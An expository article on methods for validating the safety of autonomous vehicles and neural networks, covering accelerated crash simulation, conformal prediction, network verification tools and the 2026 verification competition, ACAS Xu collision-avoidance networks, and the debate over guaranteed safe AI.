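Simulating traffic is harder than simulating three conditions at a crossing, because dozens of drivers react to one another for minutes. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated drivers around a test car to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre at moments when it could cause a crash. Ordinary training failed because such moments are so rare, so they discarded the 99% of time steps in which nothing critical could happen and trained on the rest. In this traffic the car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 drives of 400 metres, compared with 1.6 in 10 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the first rate agreed with the second. The accelerated method needed an average of 91,000 drives to estimate the rate to within 30%, whereas ordinary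 simulation needed 190 million.

One variant of the training produced more and more crashes as it went on, yet underestimated the crash rate. The researchers could see this because they had also simulated 234 million ordinary drives for comparison. A developer who uses the method to avoid running that many simulations would not have the data to detect the error this way.

Several of the same researchers have since built a test for outside assessors, who have no access to a car's software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Autoware, a free driving program widely used in research. In about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town, Autoware crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking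 for. For example, when another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one particular position relative to the car, Autoware replanned its route and then did not move. Its developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the test uses a model of a human driver in place of the car to decide which manoeuvres are dangerous. Assessors can therefore test any car without knowing how it works, but the simulated traffic concentrates on situations that are hard for people. A driverless car may fail where a human driver would have no trouble, such as behind a stopped school bus, and the test is not especially likely to produce those situations.

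### Covering the operating domain

Testers can also list the situations in the operating domain and test each one. Ten conditions with four possible values each have over a million combinations, so testers need a reason to think one test can stand for many. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes a test will probably pass similar ones, and that a harder test stands for a smaller range of similar tests. They test 14 driving skills this way. To test how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in, they took speeds and distances from 11,701 recorded cases, left out those that were trivial or physically impossible to survive, and chose 36 tests, spaced most closely where the car would have to brake hardest. If a car passes all 36, they conclude that it has the skill, with a confidence calculated from their assumption. Autoware passed the tests for 6 of the 14 skills. It hit a pedestrian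 crossing outside a crosswalk in 79% of cases.

The roundabout fault appeared only at one precise position, so a car could have passed tests on either side of it. Failures of learned software can be just as isolated, and a confidence figure calculated on the assumption that they aren't will be too high.

The number of scenarios can also be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a published set of 52 scenarios in which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

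A failure rate depends heavily on how common each situation is, and a list of situations doesn't include this information. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, and one with the opposite mixture measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes that engineers record how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another, then use an algorithm to calculate the probability of every combination. Wiesbrock does this for driverless trains, covering weather, track, signals and people near the line.

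*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) estimates the failure rate separately for each situation and combines the estimates as p = Σ P(s) p(s), where P(s) is how often situation s occurs and p(s) is the failure rate in it. If winter raises the share of night crossings from a tenth to four tenths, the overall failure rate of a robot that errs only at night quadruples, and the developer can calculate this without new tests. Applying the method to a pedestrian-detection network revealed weaknesses and data gaps that a single average had hidden. The method still assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, so the result depends on dividing up the domain sensibly.

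### Whether the simulator is right

The main objection to all these methods is that they measure failures in a simulator, using assumed frequencies of conditions. More runs reduce only the statistical error. In the worked example, if each of the three conditions really occurs at one crossing in 50, the robot fails eight times as often as estimated. If glare and illuminated advertisements always occur together, because both occur after dark, it fails a hundred times as often. The standard error would be 9% in either case. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real outcomes.

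Developers can check some of this against the real world. If the three conditions are independent, a fleet the size of Starship's should meet any two of them together about 12 times a day. If the recordings show hundreds of such crossings a day, the developer knows the independence assumption is wrong without waiting for a failure. The developer can also set up all three conditions on a test track and see whether the robot fails as the simulator predicts. A failure that occurs once in a million crossings on the street may occur every time on the track. But these checks test only what is already in the simulator. If it leaves out reflections from wet roads, comparing advertisements won't reveal the omission.

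Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes matched real statistics, so the close match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic. Predicting crashes in a town whose data was not used in the adjustment would be a better test. The simulator also gave Autoware the exact position of every vehicle instead of simulating the car's sensors, so the tests could not reveal sensing errors. The researchers name the sensors and the realism of human behaviour as the main gaps between their simulation and the road. They also drove a real car running Autoware around a test track among virtual vehicles and saw similar kinds of crash, but this demonstration did not measure a crash rate.

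The accuracy a simulator needs depends on the claim. Autoware's crash rate was 1,000 times the human rate, so a simulator that was wrong by a factor of ten would still support the conclusion that Autoware drives far worse than people. To show that a car is 20% safer than a human driver, the simulator's error would have to be below 20%, and these comparisons don't come close to establishing that level of accuracy.

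Warner and colleagues avoid measuring the truck's real sensors by assuming errors as large as the sensor's specification allows. They argue that if the truck is safe with those errors, it should be at least as safe with any sensor that meets the specification. This is a sensible way to deal with an unknown frequency, but it doesn't account for how long errors last. The assumed errors vary randomly from moment to moment, whereas a real sensor might place a vehicle a metre too far to the left for several seconds, which could be more dangerous than a larger error that soon averages out. DNV accepts that any such bound on the failure rate depends on the simulator and the assumed frequencies, but argues that it is still useful if the assumptions are stated openly so that others can challenge them.

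### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses real examples to set a safety margin for a network that has already been trained. It needs neither a simulator nor assumed frequencies. For the robot, the developer collects n crossings at which it was unsafe to go, leaving out any used in training, and records how safe the network scored each one. A high score at one of these crossings is a dangerous mistake. To limit the error rate to α, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold (the brackets mean rounding up). In service, the robot goes only if the score is above the threshold. With 999 examples and an α of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score.

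The guarantee depends on one assumption, that the next unsafe crossing is *exchangeable* with the examples, meaning that all orders of the 1,000 crossings are equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance that it lands in the top ten, above the threshold, is 1%. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the same procedure to limit how often a robot accepts an action that will spill something. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends the method for learned systems because it requires no assumptions about how the network works. The guarantee holds even if the network is bad, but the threshold will then be so high that the robot hardly ever moves.

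The method cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/(n + 1). With 999 examples, the strictest usable threshold is the highest score, and a new unsafe crossing has a one in 1,000 chance of scoring above it. A lower error rate would require a score ranked beyond the end of the list. The threshold is then infinite, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes, and the robot meets the target only by never crossing. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) finds the same limit for software agents, however good the agent is.

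If the road is unsafe at one crossing in ten, the robot's target allows an error at one unsafe crossing in 100,000. The developer then needs 99,999 unsafe examples, which take about a million crossings to collect. This is a third of what the rule of three requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this from a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence for the set the developer did collect. When the threshold is the highest of n scores, the chance that the true error rate exceeds ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The rule of three comes from the same formula, so 95% confidence takes 300,000 unsafe examples, or the same 3 million crossings.

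Exchangeability fails when conditions change. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) mentions weather, lighting and new sensors as likely causes in driving, and a software update has the same effect. Developers can correct for some changes by weighting each example by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, as in importance sampling, but they must know those frequencies.

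The error rate is also an average, so the rate at night can be much higher. A developer can calibrate separately for day and night, which takes perhaps 1,000 examples for each. But *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the error rate for each individual input without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

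## Proving properties of a neural network

A trained network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions. A computer can use the formula to work out limits on the output for a whole range of inputs without trying each one. This kind of proof needs no assumption about how the inputs arise, unlike a statistical bound or a conformal threshold, but it is difficult because it takes a lot of calculation.

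### A proof for two hidden units

Most networks in this field use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A simple example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Its output is y = h₁ + h₂. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

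The simplest method carries intervals through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. That bound is correct but too weak, because the calculation allows both units to reach 1 together. This can't happen, since h₁ is positive only when x₁ is larger and h₂ only when x₂ is larger.

Splitting the inputs into two halves fixes this. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, x₂ − x₁ is never positive, so h₂ is zero and y equals h₁, which is at most 1. Where x₂ ≥ x₁, h₁ is zero and y equals h₂, which is also at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so the property holds. No smaller bound would be true, since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 1.

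Carrying limits from layer to layer like this is called *bound propagation*, and modern tools do it with straight lines instead of intervals. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. With z = x₁ − x₂, this gives h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−z + 1)/2. When the tool adds these two bounds, z cancels and y ≤ 1 follows without splitting. This works because the lines show how both units depend on z, which the intervals left out. However, the line and the curve usually have a gap between them, and these gaps add up in a deep network, so tools still have to split.

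*Branch and bound* automates the splitting. The tool calculates a bound for the whole input set, and if the bound is too loose to prove the property, it divides the set in two and repeats the process on each part. It can halve an input's range or split on whether a particular unit is active (its input is positive). Tools usually also search for a counterexample. For the false property y ≤ 0.9, finding the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would end the search.

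A *constraint solver* looks for a counterexample, meaning values of x₁ and x₂ that satisfy the network's equations and make y greater than 1. If it shows that there are none, it has proved the property. Once the solver has chosen which units are active, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which are easy to solve. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, so two units have four and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

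*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to avoid most of them. Its solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It gives each unit one variable for the value before the ReLU and another for the value after it, allows the two to be inconsistent temporarily, and then corrects them. It splits on a unit only after correcting it five times. After splitting on about a tenth of the units, the solver could often determine the state of all the others.

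Verification can still be very slow in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any logical formula of a certain standard type into a network that can produce a particular output only if the formula can be true. A tool that was fast on every network would therefore provide a fast way to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one.

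A verification method is *sound* if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always produces either a proof or a counterexample. Using intervals without splitting is sound but incomplete, because it leaves y ≤ 1 undecided. Unsoundness is more dangerous than incompleteness because a developer could rely on a false proof and put a dangerous network on the road, whereas an inconclusive result may waste the developer's time.

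### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams, one of which withdrew. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools.

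The organisers give each tool a network, a property and a time limit, and run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. A tool that guesses therefore gains points only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. The regular track had 24 sets of problems, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and included 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The networks included image classifiers, malware detectors, aircraft and power-grid controllers, and image generators. The smallest had about 100 parameters and the largest 138 million, far fewer than a large language model has.

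α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and adjusts the slopes of its lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92% and gave no wrong answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third with 79%.

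These percentages depend heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them concern two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that its author entered as a baseline, solved 46% of the total. The winner's results on individual sets give a better idea of what is hard:

| Networks | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
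|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

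The difficulty of proving a property depends on the network's size and type, how developers trained it, and the size of the input set. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network but ran out of time on over a third of the problems for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, they check the counterexample. If no tool produces a valid one, the reported proof counts. One entrant, SobolBox, openly relies on this rule. It searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and may report that the property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound", but the organisers credited it with 204 of them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. It got the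 points because no other tool produced a counterexample, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

Some problem sets are designed to catch such errors. One contains counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer of the competition on that set. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong answers in total. In the long term, the organisers want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. A bug in the tool would then matter much less, because a developer would only have to trust the checker.

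### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after almost every step. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format keeps only about seven significant digits. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Two machines that add the same network's terms in different orders can therefore produce slightly different outputs, and can make different decisions when two options have almost equal scores.

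In earlier years the organisers accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the property. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem. Suppose the property is that a network's output never exceeds 1 for inputs in a permitted range, and that this is true. One tool could prove the property while another submitted an input just outside the range, with an output of 1.00001, and both answers would have counted as correct.

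In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the permitted set, and they recalculated the output with one fixed version of the software. If the recalculated output violates the property with no error allowed, the counterexample is accepted and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only with an allowed error of up to 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses any. The organisers concede this is a compromise. Their reference calculation is rounded, so for a borderline input it shows only what one program does on one machine.

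Proof tools also round their calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt their equations if it exceeded one in a million, but they acknowledged this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say their tool remains sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

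A developer can deal with much of the problem by proving that the correct output wins by a margin larger than any possible rounding error. If a tool proves that the score for "stop" exceeds the score for "go" by at least 0.001, and the rounding errors on the robot's own chip can never add up to that much, the robot will output "stop". The developer therefore needs a bound on the rounding errors of that particular chip and software. Alternatively, the developer can limit the network to a finite list of inputs and run it on all of them, which researchers have tried for aircraft.

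### A decision table too large for the aircraft

Airliners carry equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision and recommends a way to avoid it. The established system, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table calculated in advance, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Engineers describe an encounter by a few quantities, such as distance, direction and speed, and divide each into steps to form a grid. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing or changing advice. A computer works backwards from the moment of collision to score each manoeuvre at every grid point. In flight, the system interpolates between the scores at neighbouring grid points and recommends the manoeuvre with the best result.

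ACAS Xu, the version for drones, advises on turns as well as climbs and descents. Its turn advice is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Seven quantities describe the encounter, so the grid is very large. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) put the raw result of the calculation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers reduced the turn table by a factor of about 180, it exceeded 2 gigabytes, whereas a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

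Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. An early prototype used 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft reach the same height, and needed less than 3 megabytes. Regulators have accepted ACAS X with its table, but the networks remain a research project. A network that matches the table at every point checked may still give bad advice between those points. Engineers had tested earlier systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks.

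"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" checks ten properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Two required that a network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions, and both held for all 42 networks tested. Another limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing and timed out on the other four. For one property, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

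Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex gave an answer. The researchers then judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. So a counterexample may reveal a fault in the property rather than in the network.

The tools have become much faster since then. The 2026 competition included the same ten properties, four of them on all 45 networks. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the one property on which Reluplex had failed completely.

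### Safety nets and the space between grid points

Proving those ten properties does not show that the network always gives the same advice as the table. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, obtain that agreement with a *safety net*, a small table of corrections to the network. They run the network on every grid point and, wherever its advice differs from the original table's, store the original advice in the small table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

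The researchers built safety nets for two simplified, openly available systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The turn system has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and the networks gave the right advice at 99.65% of the points on average. The climb system has nine networks with about 4 million points each, and they were right at 97.77%. The small tables therefore hold about 7,500 corrections for the turn system and 810,000 for the climb system. The researchers checked each network on the same points they trained it on, which would be a mistake in a sample test but is acceptable here because the network only has to memorise a finite list.

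The networks and corrections take 4.76 MiB for turns and 222.83 MiB for climbs (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). The researchers compare this with at least 4,096 MiB for the full table, but that table covers a much larger system and stores a value for every manoeuvre. A plain list of the best advice at each grid point, at half a byte per point, would take about 1 MiB for turns and 17 MiB for climbs and give exactly the same advice as the safety net. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the climb system to about 20 MiB, but even then the network would save no memory at this scale.

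The full ACAS Xu might be different. The researchers estimate that each of its subsystems would need about 1.2 billion points, and a plain list for just one would more than fill the flight computer's memory. But they have not built a safety net for the full system, which they expect to be considerably larger than their prototypes. The network would also have to imitate a more complicated policy, so it might make more mistakes.

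A real aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, so the safety net rounds the measured situation to the nearest one and gives the advice for that point. The advantage is that the network never receives an unchecked input. However, the original table interpolates between points, so the two systems can give different advice for the same situation. The turn system has 41 values for the direction of the intruder. If they are evenly spaced around the circle, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, this moves the intruder's position by almost 800 feet. For comparison, a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Checking every grid point doesn't show whether such shifts are harmless.

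An earlier version of the method covered the space between grid points. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, Damour and colleagues divided the situations into 304,000 boxes with grid values as their boundaries. For each box, they used verification tools to try to prove that any advice the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. If the proof failed, the system stored the table's entry for that box. The proofs succeeded for about 95% of the boxes. Proving a box is a stronger result than checking grid points because it covers infinitely many situations, but the study fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value of the time variable. The German study also fixed the speeds, but it covers all eight time values for the turn system. Its researchers leave extending their guarantee to continuous ranges for future work. They also argue that checking every point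 would meet several objectives that European regulators have proposed for aviation AI.

### Proofs about a whole flight

Even if the network agreed perfectly with the table at every moment, that would only show that it is as safe as the table. A property such as "never clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead" concerns one decision, while a collision results from a sequence of decisions and the movements between them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines the sequence, assuming in the system's favour that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each instruction immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

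They also rounded the situation before giving it to the network, which left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on each one. Their program then works backwards from the collisions. For each group of situations in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same height, it calculates where they could have been one second earlier, and keeps only the situations in which the network would have given the instruction that led there. It repeats this step until no situations remain or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, the program has found a complete flight that ends in a collision.

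The program started from 1,267,200 groups and usually found such a flight in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the flights with the original networks, without rounding, and still found collisions. In one, a faster aircraft approached from behind, and the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path when the network turned it back into that path. Engineers often judge collision-avoidance systems by how much they reduce the total number of near collisions, and a system could do well on that measure while causing some near collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

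Random simulation finds these flights much less often. In 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same height, there were about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, or one collision in about 21 million encounters. In 150 million of these encounters, the fastest drone that collided was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. A large random sample can therefore leave much of the operating domain unexplored. The result doesn't show that such a fast collision is likely in real traffic, because both methods treated all speeds alike.

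With the drone's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program found no collisions, and Bak and Tran report a proof of safety after 32 minutes of computing. The proof applies to the version with rounding, not to the original networks. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of situations can extend the method to continuous time, but they did not do this.

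An earlier proof for a simpler turn system allowed for inexact sensors and slow pilots, but it covered only one speed for each aircraft and took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran needed about a minute for their larger networks at the same two speeds, but they assumed ideal conditions. Researchers have therefore had to choose between covering many speeds and modelling imperfect pilots and sensors.

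The backward search also suggested a cause for one of the collisions. Just before impact, the intruder's direction changed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers, and its advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right. Christensen and colleagues suspect the same jump causes many of their turn networks' mistakes. They suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle, which change smoothly where the angle jumps.

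### What robustness proofs say about image classifiers

The aircraft networks have five inputs with clear physical meanings, so engineers can specify what the network should do when an intruder is ahead. They can't do the same for a network that takes in a camera image as thousands of pixel values, so researchers usually prove *local robustness*. A network is robust at an image x, for a limit δ, if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most δ. The limit is often 2/255, which means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 2.

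For the competition, researchers supplied image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. One classifier labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds for each image, α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were both correctly labelled and robust to changes of 2/255, and left 6.6% undecided. A similar classifier, trained for changes of 8/255, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the proven share was 35.5%. Much of the accuracy is lost in training, before any proof is attempted, which is a serious drawback for a machine that has to recognise people.

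The delivery robot's guarantee for a thousand red-light photographs, with changes of up to 1%, is a proof of local robustness. Neither faint sensor noise nor an attacker limited to changes of that size could make the network output "go" for any of those photographs.

But the robot will never see exactly those photographs again. A view of the same signal from a metre further left differs from the original by far more than 1% in many pixels, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The proven share of 66.0% was also measured on a sample, so it applies to new images only if the sample represents them.

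A robustness proof also doesn't establish that the network's outputs are correct. If the network labels the original photograph of a red light "go", the proof shows that it makes the same mistake for every similar image. A network that outputs "stop" for every image is perfectly robust, but it can't distinguish a red light from a green one.

Some researchers have tried to prove robustness to changes more like those in the physical world. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movement inside a room, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties. But the movements are typically limited to 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot's camera moves when a wheel crosses a crack in the pavement.

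## Whether a proof can cover the physical world

The proofs about whole flights needed assumptions about the sensors, the pilot and the other aircraft. Every proof about a physical machine, however short, needs such assumptions. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at speed *v* and must stop before the kerb, which is *d* metres away. Its brakes reduce its speed by *a* metres per second every second, so it needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. If the robot starts to brake while *v*²/(2*a*) is no more than *d*, it stops in time.

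At 1.5 metres per second, with a braking deceleration a of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.56 metres to stop. On ice that reduces a to 0.5, it needs 2.25 metres, so a robot that starts braking 0.6 metres from the kerb slides 1.65 metres into the road. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes a higher deceleration than the robot can achieve on ice.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide a quantitative guarantee, and that tests alone cannot supply one. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. The guarantee has three components: a world model, a specification, and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification in that model.

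The argument that such a system is safe therefore has three premises:

1. The world model includes everything that could happen and that matters to the specification.
2. The specification rules out the harm that people want to avoid.
3. The verifier can establish that this particular system meets the specification in that model.

The guarantee can be absolute, such as a proof that the robot will never pass the kerb, or an upper limit on the probability that the robot will. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate that would approach a correct limit if the computer ran for long enough, although they consider this weaker.

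An earlier and more ambitious proposal, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), called provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In a talk that year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Critics often attack the earlier and later proposals together, but an objection to absolute proof doesn't refute the later proposal's claim about probabilities.

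### An adequate world model

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the most detailed critique. It objects mainly that proofs apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its landing software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an If Anyone Builds It piece that accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, rejects such proofs for much the same reason.

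Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but argues that a model needs to be *sound* rather than exact. A sound model includes everything that can really happen, and may also include much that can't. If the robot's model allows any value of a from 0.5 upwards, the proof has to hold for all of them. The robot then starts to brake 2.25 metres from the kerb, which is earlier than necessary on dry ground but safe on that ice.

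Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in the same way. The model would list what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would check every action. Suppose the robot needs 7 seconds to cross a road. If the model assumes that no car exceeds 50 km/h, the robot can go when the nearest car is more than 97 metres away. A driver at 70 km/h breaks that assumption and covers 136 metres in the same time. Allowing for speeds up to 100 km/h raises the distance to 194 metres, which is further than the robot can see on many streets. If the model also allows any parked car to pull out at any moment, the robot can never cross a street with parked cars. Developers have to exclude some behaviour to let the robot move, but a driver may still behave that way.

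It seems possible for a model of the next few seconds on a road to be both sound and informative, since tyres and engines limit what a car can do. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that a model can be both, which seems too strong in this case. But if an AI might manipulate people, a proof would need a sound model of human psychology. Another commenter asks how anyone could build one, and nobody knows of similar limits on human psychology.

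Dickson also objects that a proof needs detailed data about the starting situation. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed. Ammann answers that a range is often enough. The robot doesn't need the exact position of every car if it can rule out any within 97 metres.

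The robot still has to get that information from sensors, which can fail. Developers can install two different kinds of sensor. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If falling snow makes both miss the same one pedestrian in 10,000, the rate of shared misses is at least a hundred times higher.

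Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the error that remains. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each crossing is one step and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each, the proof guarantees only about a 37% chance that the property holds over a million crossings.

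The developer also needs evidence for ε. By the rule of three, showing that it is at most one in a million again takes 3 million crossings, this time without an error in the model. The proof therefore still requires a large sample, but it makes failures easier to count, because a log can record a car that exceeded the model's maximum speed even if the car came nowhere near the robot. The log doesn't include events that the sensors miss.

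Some machines work well with a rough model. Ammann mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but nobody has certified a limit on the simulation's error. That is acceptable in table tennis, where a wrong prediction usually results in a lost point.

### "Do not hit a pedestrian"

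A developer might specify that a robot that steers by camera must output "stop" for every image that shows a pedestrian in its path. A computer can check whether the output is "stop", but it also needs a rule for deciding whether the image shows a pedestrian in the robot's path. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, and the rule has to turn them into a yes or no.

A rule that defines a pedestrian by shape, such as an upright figure with two legs, excludes someone in a wheelchair and includes a shop dummy. The developer could instead use a second neural network as the definition, an option Dalrymple and colleagues list. The proof would then show that the robot stops whenever the second network detects a pedestrian. If that network misses someone, the specification allows the robot to hit them.

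A better network would not solve the whole problem, because an image is only evidence of whether a pedestrian is present. A bus shelter poster with a life-size photograph of a man can produce the same three million numbers as a real man. Any rule that uses only those numbers must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

The specification can instead set a geometric condition on the street: while the robot is moving, its distance from every human body stays above zero. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such *system-level* specifications, which can be precise even when nobody can define correct object detection. But this moves the difficulty from the specification to the world model, which must describe how people in the street give rise to pixels and how reliably the network turns those pixels into positions.

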